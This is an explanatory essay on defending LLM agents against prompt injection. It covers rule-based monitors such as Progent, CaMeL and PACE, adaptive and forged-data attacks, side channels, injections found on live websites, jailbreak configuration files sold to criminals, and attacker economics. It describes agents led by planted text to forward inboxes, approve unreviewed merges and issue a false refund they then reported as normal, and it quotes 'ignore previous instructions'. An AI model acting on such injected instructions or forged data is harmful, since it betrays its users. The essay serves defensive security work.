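Most of the theory behind enforcing rules outside the model dates from the 1970s. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups today's agent defenses by the older ideas they rely on.

Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force set three requirements for a reference monitor. Every action must pass through it, attackers must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. The principle of least privilege, from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An agent asked to summarize the week's mail, for example, should only have permission to read mail.

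Information-flow control labels each piece of data with where it came from or who may see it, and anything made from that data inherits the label. A summary of a stranger's email would carry the same label as the email. Under a strict version that Biba proposed in 1977, a program that has read untrusted data counts as untrusted and may no longer authorize important actions. An email assistant under that rule could do very little after opening its first email from outside, so some newer systems label individual values instead of the whole agent.

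A good place to apply all three ideas is just before a tool call. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-DPT* that the software around the model can then see the proposed action and the system's state, and can still stop the action.

A single check on sending email also works wherever the stranger's text came in, while the office's developers would have to add a text filter to email, shared files and web pages separately. If they later connect the assistant to a chat channel, the check covers that too.

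A monitor that allows only what its rules permit can block even exits that nobody thought of. For example, it would refuse the calendar invitation that the office's developers forgot to put on their map. But if the monitor checks only tool calls, the image in the summary would still get past it.

### A harmless call through Progent

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a reference monitor that enforces least privilege. Its policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and the values the agent may use with it. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

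In one example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice requests. Before the agent sees any outside text, a language model reads the user's request and writes a first policy that permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent needs three more tools to do this, so the policy-writing model proposes adding them to the policy.

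Progent compares the old and new policies with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of rules allows anything the other does not. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Adding three tools fails this test, so the change needs approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy-writing model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient, a change that passes the test.

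The agent then reads twenty recent emails, one of which contains an injection that gets it to try to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent receives an explanation and carries on. It next makes the harmless call, a Slack message to the user with the summary. Without using a language model, Progent finds that no rule forbids the call and that one allows this recipient, and it lets the message through unchanged.

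Approval is the weak point. Alice's to-do list and the stranger's injection both arrive by email, and following either would require more tools. The solver can prove that each would widen the policy, but someone still has to decide which to accept. However, only 6% of policy updates in Shi and colleagues' tests needed approval.

### A harmless call through CaMeL

CaMeL, which a team including Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, relies on information-flow labels. It builds on Willison's proposal to split an agent's work between two models.

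Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a client the document named in the meeting notes. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and the client's address, fetches the document and sends it. The privileged model never reads the notes. A quarantined model reads them and returns the name and address, but it has no tools, so an injection in the notes cannot make it send anything.

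With the two models alone, anyone who can edit the notes could replace the client's address with their own, and the program would send them the document without any change to the plan. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may read it. When a sensitive action uses a value from untrusted content, the interpreter can block the action or ask the user, as TechSpot explains.

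Suppose the office's policy lets a document go to anyone who has permission to read it. The address comes from the notes, which count as untrusted, but the client is on the document's list of readers, so the email goes out. If an attacker had replaced the address with one not on the list, the policy would have blocked the call.

### Results on fixed attacks

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate per test case from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every new permission, so these results depended on a language model writing sensible policies. The first policy, with no updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

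CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of its published results. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It also used almost three times as many tokens.

Both systems did worse when another team ran them on newer models. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 35% to 60% of AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, while undefended agents completed 63% to 76%. The most effective type of attack against CaMeL succeeded in 0.3% of cases on one model but 36% on another. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed no more than 4% of tasks. On a third benchmark, PASB, the most effective attacks on Progent succeeded in 62.5% to 80% of cases, compared with 85% to 97.5% with no defense.

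Li and colleagues were comparing these systems with their own, and a policy-based defense is only as good as the policies it is given, so the figures may not show either system at its best. But the figures do show that a rate near 1% on AgentDojo is weak evidence of how Progent will do elsewhere.

### An attacker who knows about the rules

These tests all used fixed attacks. Many text-based defenses had also looked strong against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attackers got past them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with adaptive attacks. They work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle.

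Their attack targeted the one part of Progent that can be fooled with words, the model that writes the policy. The injected text presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorized, in the hope that the policy-writing model would add a permission for it. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal was carried out, averaged over three runs:

| Application | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
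|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its milder wording, meant to reassure the policy-writing model, also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker could instead use whichever attack works better on each application. That would give an average of 4.8%, which is a fairer estimate of what this attacker could achieve than 2.6%.

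The averages also include an application in which no attack succeeded even without a defense. Across the other two, Progent reduced the standard attack's success rate from about 39% to 6%.

The test has other limits. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly weak model, and the same model wrote the policies. The test covered only the first eight user tasks in each application. Three runs gave nearly identical results, so the measurement is repeatable, but it may not apply to other agents. Most importantly, the test used a single handwritten attack template, whereas Nasr and colleagues' attackers revised their attacks over many attempts. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about fifteen times as many model calls.

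Two other results support this. Shi and colleagues' own adaptive attacks on Progent succeeded in roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of cases, and the *AutoDojo* attacker did far worse against Progent than against an undefended agent. None of these studies tested an optimized attack with full access to the model, or one restricted to actions the policy already allows. The evidence so far favors rules over detectors, but attackers have put much less effort into breaking the rules.

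### Leaks through permitted calls

Even when a monitor checks every call, the pattern of calls can leak information. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list three side channels of this kind: how many times a loop repeats, whether an error occurs, and how long a step takes. If the number of requests to a harmless web page depends on a secret number, whoever runs the page can learn the secret by counting the requests. ZombieAgent exploited a similar gap in ChatGPT by encoding data in the choice among permitted addresses.

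The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in its own system. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks when private data indirectly influences the agent's actions, so it can restrict what the agent does inside a loop that depends on that data.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Most of these systems label everything the user types as trusted, including any text by a stranger that the user pasted in. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed form of FIDES, a labeling system from Microsoft researchers, data counts as trusted if someone forgot to label it.

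Some harms involve no forbidden action. Progent does not check the agent's written answers, so an injection can still produce a misleading summary. It also cannot stop an attacker from persuading a shopping agent to prefer one permitted product over another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, which are hard to write by hand.

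### False data

The most serious remaining route uses no injected instruction. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send the lease to whoever requested it in the accountant's latest email. A stranger sends an email whose text copies the format the assistant's software uses to display messages from the accountant. The assistant mistakes it for a message from the accountant and sends the lease to the address it gives. The assistant has followed the user's instruction, but with false information about who wrote the email.

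*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's data into trusted data, such as the sender's name that the mail system supplies, and untrusted data, such as the body of the email. The attack makes the model read some of the untrusted data as trusted. A language model may accept a rough imitation of a data format that a conventional program would reject.

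They added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tried them on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Ordinary injected instructions had almost stopped working on it, succeeding in 0.2% of cases with no added defense. The forged data succeeded far more often:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Detector on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
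| Plan fixed in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random tags on the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| CaMeL's two models without labels | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% |

The detector flagged none of the 108 attacks, because the forged text contained nothing that looked like an instruction. Progent stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It could stop an attack only when a rule restricted the value the attacker had falsified.

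CaMeL's normal mode did badly because of a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from untrusted text, the value lost its label and passed the policy check as if it were safe. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's creators. PraisonAI's developers had to fix the same kind of missed code path several times.

Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% undefended and 81.4% with Progent. With the random tags, it completed 83.3%, only slightly below the undefended rate. The tags work because an attacker cannot guess which tag marks a real field. They failed mainly on tasks such as adding up a list of payments, where the model included a forged entry even though its tag was wrong.

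The attack also worked on commercial products. In one demonstration, the description of a proposed code change imitated the record of a completed review. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI treated the review as done and asked the user to approve the merge without looking at the code. The explanation they showed the user relied on the forged record. All three vendors acknowledged the reports.

These results correct the office's attack graph. The formula for the theft had a single condition $F$, that the model follows the injected text, and blocking $F$ appeared to stop every route. With $G$ for "the model mistakes a stranger's data for trusted data", the formula becomes

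$$\text{theft} = (E_1 \lor E_2 \lor E_3) \land (F \lor G) \land (D_1 \lor D_2) \land (X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3)$$

Some routes now stay open even if the model never obeys a stranger's instructions. Blocking every outbound channel would still close them all. But a check on those channels must verify that the address really came from the accountant, which is impossible for a rule that uses only the tool and the address.

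Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for these defenses. If a user wants meeting requests added to a calendar automatically, a stranger's email must be able to trigger an action. Asking the user to approve each action brings back the requests that people stop reading.

### Attacks spread over several steps

A rule that judges each call separately can also miss an attack in which every step looks acceptable. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, tested this on twelve five-stage attacks. Even an ideal policy for each task missed four of them, because every step stayed within what the task allowed. A cruder rule, which restricted the agent once it had read outside text, rejected ten of twelve legitimate jobs. Their own system, which records where data has been, caught all twelve attacks with no false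 alarms. That perfect score means little because they tested their own system on very few cases, but the failures of the simpler rules are plausible.

For a larger test, published in October 2026 as *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues collected 479 pairs of runs by Claude Code and Codex. Each pair has a normal run and an attacked run of the same task. In every attacked run, at least two connected steps led to the harm while the agent carried on with its work. In one case, an agent had correctly issued two refunds. A false note in the payment system's reply suggested that an earlier refund had never arrived, and three steps later the agent issued another one for $3,612.59. It listed that refund in an otherwise complete report.

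The test shows an auditor the history of a run up to an action with lasting or outside effects, and the auditor must pass or block the action before it happens. The 479 pairs contain 3,112 such decisions. The researchers' own auditor splits the action into parts, such as the amount and the recipient, and asks a language model where each part came from. It blocks the action if a source that an attacker could reach had an unjustified effect on any part and either steered the decision directly or contradicts other evidence. Ordinary code checks that the passages the model cites exist.

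| Auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 5 | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| New auditor, Claude Code runs | 86.1% | 6.0% |
| New auditor, Codex runs | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS (an earlier auditor), Claude Code runs | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| ARGUS, Codex runs | 47.3% | 15.8% |

This is a large improvement over ARGUS and shows that an auditor can often recognize the decisive action in time. The false alarms would still be a nuisance. Each run has slightly more than three of these decisions, so if mistakes were spread evenly, the new auditor would interrupt about a fifth of normal runs.

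The auditor is also a guard model, so an attacker could try to influence its judgment, but the test excluded attacks on the auditor. The injected text was fixed before each run, and nobody revised it to get past the auditor. The 86% therefore applies to attackers who do not know the auditor is there.

### Computing a cut before each call

Deciding where to stop a staged attack is a version of the cut-set problem in which the graph changes at every step. PACE (Li et al., October 2026) solves the problem again before each tool call.

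PACE keeps a graph of the values the agent has handled, with links showing where each came from and which calls used it. When the agent proposes a call, PACE adds links from the call's values to its effect. Paths in the graph start at private data or anything an outsider could have influenced, and end at an unsafe effect. Links from past calls get infinite weight because nobody can undo them. PACE then finds the set of new links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the starting points from the unsafe effect. In practice, it either removes the tainted values from the call or blocks the call. A second check compares the call's effects with permissions that software derives from the user's request.

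Li and colleagues describe two versions. The certified version guarantees that no recorded path leads from the starting points to the unsafe effect, and that the user's request authorizes every effect listed in the tool's description. This guarantee covers only what is recorded. PACE recognizes private text that the agent has copied or re-encoded, but it can miss text that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up, and a tool may have effects that are missing from its description.

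All the experiments used the other version, which can restore a blocked call if the permission check accepts it. Restoring the call also restores the path, so the guarantee about paths no longer holds. Testing the checks separately shows why this version allows calls to be restored. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, the path check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. The permission check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 64.6% of tasks. On AgentDyn, PACE found something to cut in 88% of the calls it examined. When an agent reads outside text, that text soon influences nearly everything it does, so a cut based on influence alone blocks nearly all of its actions.

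On AgentDojo, the most effective type of attack succeeded against the tested version of PACE in 0% to 8.1% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 48% to 100% without a defense. Agents using PACE completed almost as many tasks as before. An adaptive attack search on one model succeeded against the undefended agent in 21 of 30 cases and against PACE in none, though with so few cases the true rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. Most of this protection seems to come from the permission check, which is closer to Progent's approach than to a cut.

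### Computing a cut after an alarm

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that acts after something has gone wrong. It is designed for groups of agents that pass work to one another, where other agents may have read a bad result before anyone notices it. In the paper's tests, canceling only the faulty agent with a standard framework avoided further harm in only 12 of 42 runs. Canceling every agent always avoided it but lost all the unfinished work.

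Airlock records which agent has read what. After an alarm, it traces the bad result to every agent that used it and computes the least disruptive set of permissions to revoke or tasks to pause. It considers only revocations and pauses whose commands can arrive before the harmful action does. Because the agents keep working during the calculation, Airlock may at first restrict more than it needs to. It lifts the extra restrictions once every machine has confirmed its commands.

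After that confirmation, Airlock guarantees that no contaminated action gets through any exit it checked, provided that the alarm identified the true source and every action passes through Airlock's software. The guarantee does not cover harm before the confirmation or attackers who adapt to evade Airlock.

Airlock was tested in a building with real lamps and a shared calendar. After a false booking, agents without Airlock carried out 135 wrong actions once the alarm had sounded, while agents with it carried out none. Pausing every contaminated agent left all six of the users' questions about the schedule unanswered. The computed cut revoked only the permission to act, so the assistant could still answer questions, and it answered five of the six correctly. Confirmation typically took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. But in a stress test with up to 63 sites, the records fell more than a minute behind,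 and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm.

PACE can stop the first harmful call, while Airlock acts only after an alarm. Both can cut only the paths they have recorded.

### Removing a capability

A much simpler approach is to remove something the attack needs. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, allows an agent at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. If a job requires all three, the agent must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers changes such as deleting files.

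For data theft, each of the three properties is a cut set, so completely removing any one of them blocks every route. This requires no labels or per-request policy, and forged data can't get around it, but it makes the assistant less useful. If the office's assistant reads only colleagues' email, it can't summarize the quotes from moving companies. Without the inbox and shared files, it has nothing to work on. If it can't send data out, it can still write the summary, but the user has to open links and send replies. Most offices would probably choose the last option, which is close to what Lockdown Mode does.

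Removing tools for each request is less drastic but works less well. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a filter that asks a language model which tools a task needs and removes the rest. The filter completed fewer tasks than Progent and let more attacks through, because the agent can use any remaining tool for any purpose, including the attacker's. When Li and colleagues tried such a filter on another benchmark, the agents completed as many tasks as before, but the most effective attacks still succeeded in 31% to 59% of cases. Neither result measures the Rule of Two itself, since such a filter can leave an agent with all three properties.

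The rule also permits some harmful combinations. An agent that reads strangers' email and can change a non-sensitive calendar has only two of the properties, but a stranger could still get it to delete next week's appointments. If an assistant has to answer strangers' questions from private files, the rule allows it only under supervision, and an office that doesn't want to approve every reply has to go back to writing rules for each tool call.

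## Do real attackers change route, or do some give up?

Nearly everyone known to have bypassed one of these fixes was a researcher. Researchers have good reason to keep trying when a fix blocks them, as Radware did when it found ZombieAgent within weeks of the ShadowLeak repair. A criminal who only wants money can pick another victim, return to an older kind of fraud, or stop. Finding out which of these happens would require tracking the same attackers before and after a fix.

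### Injections on live websites

Security companies have begun to count injections in real use. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes 12 cases from live websites and 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the injected text. The most common aim, found in 28.6% of the detected injections, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% tried to destroy data, and 9.5% tried to get past AI content moderation.

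One of the moderation cases was a scam advertisement for "military" sunglasses. Its page contained 24 injections, hidden or worded in different ways, all telling an AI ad checker to approve the ad. A filter could catch 23 of them and still let the ad through. Because the attacker included all the variations at once instead of waiting to be blocked, an observer would have no attempts from before and after a block to compare. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad checker in actual use.

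Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, examines two campaigns. In the first, a fake documentation site for programmers contained instructions for visiting agents to buy a $3 license. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox, where 4 paid. In the second, a site posing as a cryptocurrency service included text claiming to be the official site. Two of the 26 models treated it as official in some setups, but none did when they also had access to the real site. The first campaign's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, so they may have come from earlier scams.

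In March, Unit 42 reported a site that tries to make agents buy a pair of shoes. In July, Zscaler tied the same site to an actor with ten such sites, on themes from restaurant bookings to visa applications. Neither report mentions the overlap. The overlap suggests that one operator was running several scams, but nobody has published when the other nine sites appeared or whether a defense had stopped the shoe site. The actor may have opened all ten without ever being blocked.

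Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, which measures traffic instead of websites, found that detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of everything the company observed. Detections of short ones stayed about level. Long inputs are more typical of injections hidden in documents and web pages. The rise looks more like additional attacks than a change of route, because detections of short inputs should have fallen if attackers had abandoned them for long ones. Part of the rise may also come from agents reading more outside content.

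None of the three reports tracks the same attackers before and after a fix. The way researchers find injections also makes a change in tactics hard to see. For example, Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* verified ten cases found by searching for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". That search would miss attackers who dropped those phrases to get past filters, so they would appear to have given up.

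How often these injections work is also unclear. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) found that smaller models complied with up to 8% of injections when they received web pages as plain text, and less often when the page kept its structure. Some injections come from companies rather than criminals. Check Point Research cites a Microsoft investigation that found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of hidden instructions meant to make an AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source.

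### Criminals who use AI agents

The clearest change of method in Check Point Research's report is among criminals who want commercial AI models to help with hacking that the models would normally refuse. AI companies now patch jailbreak prompts and ban the accounts behind them almost immediately. According to the report, attackers have responded by putting their instructions in a configuration file that a coding agent loads at the start of every session. Someone who broke into Mexican government agencies did this, and criminal forums sell ready-made files.

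This is a reported case of real attackers moving after a defense improved, but the report describes a whole market and doesn't show any one person being blocked and then switching. The victim also differs from those in the other cases, because here the criminal is the agent's own user.

The same report has evidence of attackers who could change route but mostly don't. Running a free model on their own hardware would let them avoid the bans and refusals they face with commercial models. Criminals often discuss doing this, but those who tried it complained of worse results, more mistakes and expensive machines, and most went back to commercial models. Members of one ransomware group, The Gentlemen, talked about running a local model on stolen data but admitted that they didn't know how. Because they lacked the skill, they turned to an easier option and looked for the commercial service with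 the weakest restrictions.

### Langflow

Attacks on ordinary software flaws leave better records than injections do. The stronger of two possible examples of real attackers changing route involves Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents and AI workflows.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-3248, let attackers run code on a Langflow server without logging in through a feature meant for checking code. The Hacker News' *New Flodrix Botnet Variant* (2025) reports that Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in March 2025, and that attackers then used it to add servers that had not been updated to the Flodrix botnet (a network of hijacked machines).

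The developers fixed this by requiring a login for that feature, according to GitLab. But Langflow also lets owners publish workflows that anyone can run, and this second feature accepted code from strangers too. Aviral Srivastava, who reported the problem in February 2026 as CVE-2026-33017, traced both flaws to the same code-executing operation at the end of the chain (The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026)). The second flaw was therefore another path to the same weakness.

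Copying the first fix would not have closed this path, because public workflows have to work without a login. The developers needed to ensure that a stranger's code never runs, whichever feature receives it.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit the second flaw about 20 hours after its public advisory on March 17, 2026. The security company recorded the attempt on vulnerable test servers it had set up within hours of the advisory. No public exploit existed at the time, so the attackers had probably built theirs from the advisory's description. Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded six source addresses, which may have belonged to as few as two operators. Some of the attackers went on to collect passwords and access keys.

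This shows that criminals exploited a path the first fix had left open, but not that they switched to it because of the fix. Sysdig's servers did not exist while the first flaw was new, so nobody can tell whether these operators had ever exploited it.

Many attackers did not need to switch. Cashdollar (2026), in *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, reports that attackers were still exploiting the first flaw in July 2026, sixteen months after the fix. Attackers can keep using the old route as long as they find enough outdated servers.

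The security company VulnCheck has followed individual attackers for longer. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, describes two attackers watched for weeks on real Langflow installations that VulnCheck had deliberately left vulnerable. One broke in through the 2025 flaw in April 2026, installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and used a different flaw on the same machine in June. This real criminal used two routes to one target, but a fix can't explain the second route, because nobody had patched the machine in between and the attacker was already inside.

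Reiter and colleagues also list the Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited, with one before 2026 and eleven more by mid-August of that year. An operator who patched only one of them would have left attackers many others to use. VulnCheck could test whether attackers switch flaws by patching half of its decoy servers in the middle of a campaign and seeing which attackers return through another flaw.

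### n8n

The second candidate is n8n, a platform for automating workflows, including ones that use AI. Its users can write short expressions that n8n evaluates as a workflow runs. CVE-2025-68613 let a logged-in user write an expression that escaped the evaluator and ran commands on the server.

After n8n's developers patched the original flaw, the researcher who had found it escaped the same evaluator by other means. Writing as fatihhcelik in *n8n RCE(s)*, the researcher calls the second escape "just a bypass for the initial fix". The developers' advisory, published on February 4, 2026 and reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026), confirms that it involves further exploits of the evaluator after the first repair. Three weeks later, the developers announced another escape (GitLab's *CVE-2026-27577* (2026)). Cursor's list of forbidden commands had a similar problem, because blocking some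 ways of writing a command left others available.

Attackers certainly used the first n8n flaw. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on March 11, 2026, and Intel 471's *CVE-2025-68613* links the flaw to a botnet called Zerobot. The evidence that attackers used the second flaw, the bypass, is much weaker. In *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry*, Baines argues that attackers would probably use the bypass where they could, but this is a reasonable guess rather than an observation. Baines also counted over 14,000 servers still open to the original flaw in March, which means few attackers can have needed the bypass.

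| | Langflow | n8n |
|---|---|---|
| What the first fix blocked | Strangers' code through one feature | Known escapes from the evaluator |
| What stayed open | Strangers' code through public workflows | Other escapes from the same evaluator |
| Real attacks on the first flaw | Yes | Yes |
| Real attacks on the second flaw | Yes, within about 20 hours | Not confirmed |
| Same attackers seen before and after the fix | No | No |

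Attackers would probably change route more often if patches were installed faster. With software that people install themselves, a fix protects only those who update, so attackers can keep using the old route against the rest. When OpenAI closes a route in ChatGPT, it closes for every user, and an attacker has to find a new one or leave. Hosted products would therefore be the best place to look for displaced attackers, but only the vendors have the records.

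### What happens to blocked burglars

Criminologists have studied this question for decades. They call it displacement when blocked crime moves to another place, time, target or method. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among unprotected targets.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations in which researchers had looked for displacement (crime shifting to other places, times, targets or methods) or diffusion (crime also falling beyond what the measure targeted). Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, when crime moved to nearby areas, the amount that moved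 was usually smaller than the amount prevented.

The 26% is the share of observations in which researchers found any displacement, not the share of criminals who moved. Researchers can also easily miss displacement, because they mostly look for it nearby and for a limited time.

West Germany required steering locks on all cars in the early 1960s, and car thefts fell. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones. Attackers could likewise turn to outdated Langflow servers, which lack the protections of newer versions.

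Payment fraud is closer to software, since the criminals are organized and can work from a distance. Between 2004 and 2006, British banks moved shoppers to cards with a chip and a secret number. The chip made a card hard to copy and the number made a stolen one hard to use in a shop, but neither protected purchases by telephone or online, and criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes in countries without chip readers. Figures from APACS, then the UK's payments association, show what followed:

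| Losses on UK cards | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or stolen cards | £115 million | £54 million |
| Purchases without the card present | £151 million | £328 million |
| Counterfeit cards | £130 million | £170 million |
| All card fraud | £505 million | £610 million |

The chip clearly worked against the fraud it covered, but total losses still rose, as one would expect if fraud had moved to the unprotected routes. Displacement can't explain the whole increase, though, because online shopping was growing very fast over the same years and would have brought more fraud anyway. Total losses fell after 2008, as banks added checks to online payments and more countries adopted chips.

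### What carries over to software

Blocked burglars often don't move to another target, because doing so takes effort they hadn't planned on and they know only some places and methods. Some attackers of AI agents are also limited by what they know. The ransomware group that couldn't run its own model lacked the skill, and someone who copied a working injection from a forum may not know how to fix it once it stops working.

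Displacement is probably more common in software than the 26% might suggest, for two reasons. A burglar who tries ten doors may be caught at any of them, while someone abroad who sends ten emails to an AI office assistant risks little. A route around a software fix, unlike a burglar's skill, can also spread to thousands of people in a day, and it works on every copy of the product.

Diffusion of benefits probably carries over less well to attacks on agents. Criminologists think it happens partly because offenders don't know how far a new protection extends, so they also avoid the unprotected house next door. A program that scans the internet tries every server. Some diffusion could occur if an attacker can't tell which offices have a detector and each failed attempt risks exposing the campaign, but nobody has measured this for agents.

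### Who gives up

People who think partial fixes only move attackers can cite the card figures, the speed of the attacks on Langflow's second flaw, and the adaptive tests that broke nearly every text defense. People who think partial fixes deter attackers can cite the crime reviews and the criminals who went back to commercial models. The two groups mostly have different attackers in mind, as a small calculation helps show.

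Suppose a fix has blocked the known route and finding another costs an attacker $D$. Each attempt then costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and brings in $V$. With $N$ targets, the new route is worth finding if

$$N(pV - c) > D$$

Suppose a thief sends prompt injections to ordinary offices. Each attempt costs $1 and has a 1 in 100 chance of yielding $500, so the average profit is $4 per office. If finding a new route costs $2,000, the thief must target more than 500 offices to make a profit. If the offices then install a filter that cuts the success rate to 1 in 500, the average revenue per attempt falls to $1. That only covers the attempt itself, so the thief can't recover the $2,000 however many offices they target. Any determined attacker could beat this partial mitigation, but it is enough to deter a thief who is after money.

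Suppose a spy faces the same filter and values access to one company's inbox at $1 million. Each attempt is worth $2,000 on average, and the spy can keep trying. This attacker will pay for the new route, so only a fix that closes every route will help.

Partial fixes therefore suit defenders who mainly worry about pranksters, people who copy attacks, and criminals who want many easy victims. Companies that plant flattering notes in an assistant's memory should be even easier to deter, since they have reputations to protect. State-backed groups are more likely to change route. Baines cites reporting that links attacks on n8n to MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group that scans for many different flaws at once, so a group like that already has another route when one closes.

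If some attackers give up when blocked and others change route, an office can't judge a fix by how many attacks it stops. A filter might remove 95% of the injections in the office's email without stopping the person who wants the lease.

### When finding a route gets cheap

Deterrence of this kind depends on $D$ and $c$ staying high, and AI lowers both. Check Point Research says that AI does in minutes what took a skilled attacker hours or days. Using the same invented figures, suppose an AI system can find the next route for $100 and send each attempt for 10 cents:

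| Situation | Average profit per office | Offices needed if the search costs $2,000 | If it costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, $1 per attempt | $4.00 | 500 | 25 |
| Filter, $1 per attempt | $0 | Never pays | Never pays |
| Filter, 10 cents per attempt | $0.90 | About 2,200 | About 110 |

Once attempts are cheap, even a small-time thief can earn back what he spends searching for a way around the filter, so the filter no longer stops him. People who could never have found a second route would start to behave like determined attackers.

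Sysdig cites a project tracking over 83,000 flaws, which found that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a matter of hours in 2024. Organizations take about 20 days to install a patch. Governments have responded by shortening their deadlines. Check Point reports that CISA now gives US agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and that India's cybersecurity agency advises 12 hours for critical systems. Faster patching closes the old route sooner but leaves open any route the patch missed.

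Defenders can run the same search first. A vendor has the source code and knows about the flaw before the public does, so it could spend $100 looking for a second path before announcing the fix for the first. Srivastava found Langflow's other path eleven months after the original fix. If Langflow's developers had found it in March 2025, the attackers of March 2026 would have needed a different flaw. This advantage is greatest for a vendor that can update every user at once and has a definite rule to test. It is smaller for defenders who rely on a detector that judges wording, because each search finds one more phrase to block and the attacker can search again.
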